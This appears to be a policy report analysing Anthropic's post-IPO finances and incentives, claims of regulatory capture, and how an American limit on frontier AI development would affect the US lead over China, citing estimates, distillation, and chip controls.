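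A limit that reduced Anthropic's sales could also make some of its debt more expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a deal under which Anthropic may pay for leased equipment by issuing the chipmaker Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount.

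Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, have agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom could have to pay about $43 billion under one deal. These agreements make borrowing cheaper, but they also give two more large companies a reason to want Anthropic to keep growing.

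Anthropic nevertheless has enough money for a fairly long delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at the end of September. The IPO and a private share sale brought in about $104.8 billion after costs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Together, these sums are about 3.5 times what it owes in the first 12 months, before any revenue. The contracts would make a freeze of several years very hard to bear, but they are not a reason a company could not wait 60 days or postpone a training run.

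The law does not oblige Anthropic to grow as fast as it can. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of stock can sue over that balance, but courts normally accept an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in the outcome. Mowshowitz also expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share. The $26 billion of stock that seven technology companies bought alongside the IPO generally carries no votes.

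Investors can still put pressure on a company without suing or voting. A lower share price makes it harder to raise money for the next contracts and reduces the value of employees' stock. OpenAI has avoided some of this pressure by staying private, and Altman said it had postponed its IPO to deal with safety concerns.

Anthropic's S-1 warns that safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie. It also warns that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety. But such warnings may make it easier for the company to slow down, because shareholders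 who bought after reading them can hardly claim that it hid that possibility.

### How the shares moved in November

Anthropic and its existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, the largest IPO on record. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, its first day of trading, and closed at $97. It fell below $83 the following week, according to The Straits Times.

On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model and the 14-day waiting period. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% on the day (Associated Press, in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

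The rise is poor evidence that investors like limits. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Part of the news was also old, since Anthropic had disclosed in its S-1 in October that it was delaying a new model's pretraining by more than a month. Nobody can tell from one day's trading how the shares would have moved without the essay.

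### Whether limits protect the leading companies

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that critics gained a new argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. That makes capture harder, though the leaked draft shows that companies also work on legislation in private.

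Whether a limit helps the leaders depends on its design. A ceiling on training runs stops the largest developer first and lets others catch up, and a capability threshold does much the same. A rule that sets minimum shares of compute favors companies that already have customers. Suppose at least 70% of the compute a developer runs must serve customers and at most 5% may go to capability research. Two developers each own 100 units. One has enough customers to fill 70 units, so it can run all 100 and use 5 for capability research. The other has customers for only 20, so it can run only 28.6 units, including 1.4 for capability research, and must leave the remaining 71.4 idle. A well-funded newcomer would find it very hard to overtake an established rival under that rule.

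In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing only for models above a compute threshold, with protections against political favouritism. This would exempt most small companies. But a challenger would face the full cost with its first model above the threshold, while it had little revenue, whereas Anthropic could spread the cost over a much bigger business.

Critics also accuse companies of supporting limits that would barely affect their business. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and two more models ten days before the IPO. The company did postpone a training run, but outsiders cannot see it. Amodei prefers a capability threshold, which also would not affect Anthropic's current products and contracts until a model reached it. Safety campaigners have similar doubts. Nolan reports that on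 the day of the IPO more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His main example is Mythos, which the company held back from February to June 2026. He wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the recent delays "costly". He has not said how much they cost, so outsiders have to take his claim largely on trust. But the Mythos delay was long by industry standards, and a company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to accept it.

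Anthropic's commercial and safety motives are difficult to separate because Amodei also has a safety argument for staying ahead. He thinks a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If he is right, the same decision often serves both commercial success and safety. A better test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it supports a binding rule that disadvantages it more than its rivals. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days might be such a rule, since the company with the best model has the most to lose by not using that model.

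Meta has been less willing to endorse a general slowdown. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that a slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, later warned against handing society over to AI, after reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Meta may hold this position because it is behind and wants to catch up, or because it sincerely believes that each developer can judge when to wait.

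Google and Meta signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Google DeepMind's view that some safeguards need every developer to adopt them also supports common rules. Google's commercial interests are mixed. It competes with Anthropic, but it also bought $10 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the IPO and is due at least $114.5 billion for computing power by 2033. A limit that held Anthropic back might help Google sell its own models but reduce the value of its investment and its future chip sales.

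## What a limit in the United States alone would do to its lead over China

Every limit that binds only American companies meets the objection that Chinese developers would keep going and overtake them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". President Trump sounded more relaxed in June, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "we're beating China by a lot". But Washington rejected Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development.

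Amodei accepts part of the objection. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". People still disagree about how long the lead is, and whether Chinese developers could keep up their present speed if American ones slowed down.

### How long the lead is

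ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch AI. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on its capabilities index and finds how long ago the best American model was at that level. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

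The longer figure starts from an estimate by IFP. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation from American models shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured. ChinaTalk suspects that following American work in all its forms shortens the lead by slightly more than 6.5 months.

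The growth rates used earlier give a similar answer. If both countries had the same methods, a developer with $R$ times less compute would lag by

$$L = \frac{12 \ln R}{\ln(c \times a)}$$

months. With $R = 16$, yearly compute growth of $c = 5$ and a yearly gain from methods of $a = 3$, the lag is 12.3 months. But this assumes that Chinese developers learn of every improvement at once. Without American methods they would fall further behind, so 13 to 14 months may be too low. The estimate for distillation is shakier, because it rests on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its model R1.

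| Estimate | What it measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | How long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese one | 7 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same for open models behind closed ones | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AI Futures Project | The current lead | 4 to 8 |
| AI Futures Project | Time for China to catch up if the United States halted | About 12 |
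| ChinaTalk | The current lead | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk | The lead if Chinese developers could not follow | 13 to 14 |

Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). The AI Futures Project gives both, and its forward-looking figure is longer because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from during a halt.

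Epoch AI's 2026 figure compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, so the figure is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings, which is a lenient test. If the open model must have a higher score outright, the gap is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points on the index, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

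All these measures leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk thinks that counting them would add about two months to the American lead, and its headline figures don't seem to include those months. Mythos is an extreme case. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model of that standard in February 2027. That would be eight months after Anthropic released Mythos but a year after the company began withholding it.

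Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That could still mean a lag of months, because a small percentage difference in scores can take that long to close. A joint American and British government assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July, lagged by about six months in hacking ability, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Six or seven months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the public gap.

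### How Chinese developers follow American ones

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind the leader, where there is less wind. The developers can train on American models' answers, adopt methods American companies have already proven, read published research, or benefit from stolen secrets and model weights. They can also save money by waiting, because specialised training datasets and practice environments often sell for much less a few months after frontier developers first buy them.

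Even knowing that something is possible helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is the best-documented way for Chinese developers to acquire American gains. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, which used more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, says that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its models.

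Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models stay a few months behind so consistently because developers copy each American release, and that without distillation the American lead might be "far larger than seven months". Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) replies that distillation gives a model a useful start in learning to reason but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the impact of the distillation campaigns Anthropic described very mixed.

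In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. This suggests that following American developers matters a good deal to at least one leading Chinese developer. Yet Z.ai also released a smaller model and says its new design lets it match models around three times its size.

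### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing AI development. In one, the government limits what companies put into it, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. American progress would slow, but Chinese developers would also have less to copy.

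The effect on the lead depends heavily on the size of the cut. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each halving of American research compute eventually shortens the lead by about 3.3 months. A 13-fold cut, which is roughly what the 70/25/5 split would mean for Anthropic, would shorten it by about 12 months. That would leave the United States about a month ahead, which is well within the error of the estimate. This is only a rough guide because the 16-fold figure compares total compute, and Chinese companies also use part of theirs to serve customers. But it suggests that ChinaTalk's reassurance applies better to a moderate limit than to a severe one.

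In the other scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, which includes unreleased models, to hold steady or perhaps widen. However, longer testing does not slow progress in capability inside the companies, so it would do little to reduce the dangers of automated research.

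### What would reverse the conclusion

The argument depends on how fast Chinese developers would advance without American help. Let $p$ be their speed after the limit takes effect and $q$ the American speed, both as fractions of the present pace. A lead of $L$ months then disappears after

$$t = \frac{L}{p - q}$$

months, provided that $p$ is greater than $q$. With a lead of 6.5 months:

| Chinese speed | American halt | American progress at a quarter of its speed | American progress at half its speed |
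|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the present pace | 13 months | 26 months | Never |
| 75% | 9 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 100% | 6.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year roughly matches the top row. If Beren is right about distillation, China's situation is closer to the bottom row, and an American halt could erase the lead in little more than half a year.

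There is decent evidence that Chinese developers do their own research. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise the innovations Chinese developers publish. ChinaTalk accepts that some of these innovations have been important, especially for efficiency, but argues that American innovations far outnumber them and that companies with more compute can test more ideas. Qian also doubts that Chinese talent would make a decisive difference soon. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

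Chips are at least as important. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks advanced chips to run on it. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, through legal sales, smuggling and, above all, renting chips in data centres abroad. If China lost access to all of these chips, the American compute advantage would triple to about 48-fold, a lead of about 18 months by IFP's reasoning. If the advantage instead shrank to fourfold, the lead would be 6.5 months, and distillation could eliminate it.

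A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. Analysts quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* think Huawei's chips may partly make up for the lost compute in 2027. But in January the government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, and 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales even though he thinks every month matters.

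Theft could quickly erase the American lead. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out state hackers, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. A slowdown might give the United States a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, but this argument holds only if companies use the time to improve their security.

The American lead may also be smaller than average in coding, where it matters most. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers have copied most in coding by AI agents, and are closest to the frontier there. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability less than its mathematical ability, because customers still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. AI research is largely software work, so China could begin to automate it sooner than a general index suggests.

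### Loosening a limit if the gap closes

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States can speed up again if China threatens to overtake it. The United States would have to do so while it still had enough of a lead. Suppose evaluators need two months to notice that the gap is closing, and American companies then need three months to train a better model. If China advances at half its present pace during an American halt, it gains 2.5 months over those five months. The government would therefore have to end the halt while the lead was still at least 2.5 months. A starting lead of 6.5 months would allow a halt of about eight months. If China kept its full present pace, the United States would need a lead of five months when the halt ended, so the halt could last only six weeks.

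A government that may need to lift a limit this quickly would do better with a waiting period or a share rule than with a ban on new data centres, because the effects of a ban would continue after it was lifted.

Lawmakers would also have to agree in advance on how small a lead is too small. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, any Chinese success could become a reason to lift the limit, and no lead would seem large enough to justify imposing it. Measures that lengthen the lead would help either way. IFP recommends closing gaps in the chip controls, helping companies stop distillation and developing security guidelines for model weights.

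### Sales lost to Chinese companies

ChinaTalk expects Chinese rivals to capture only part of the revenue that American companies lose, but those rivals now earn little by comparison. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 80,000 Hours. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost 5% of their sales and all of that revenue went to the six Chinese companies, the six would earn 50% more.

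The actual transfer would probably be smaller. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, so a customer who switches may pay only a cloud provider, possibly an American one, and not the developer. Chinese companies also have few chips to spare for new customers, and American rivals under the same limit would compete for much of the business. The larger risk is that foreign companies get used to building on Chinese models, which is hard to reverse and doesn't show up in sales figures. Around 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are already built on Chinese models, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

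### What China has said about slowing down

The Chinese government has rejected pacing as well. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Chinese officials also describe a ban on distillation as an unfair trade practice. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks the government takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident might change its view of releasing open models, but that it might then restrict releases without sharing what had happened.

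Chinese companies mostly talk about catching up. A co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) promised a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, wants to go further and has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance surpass Claude. The Information, however, reported that the ban was meant to avoid angering the White House.

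China has slowed its own developers before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Those rules deal mostly with political content, but officials now have an approval system that they could use against dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown out of concern for its own safety, but the Chinese government has so far said nothing that makes this a safe assumption.
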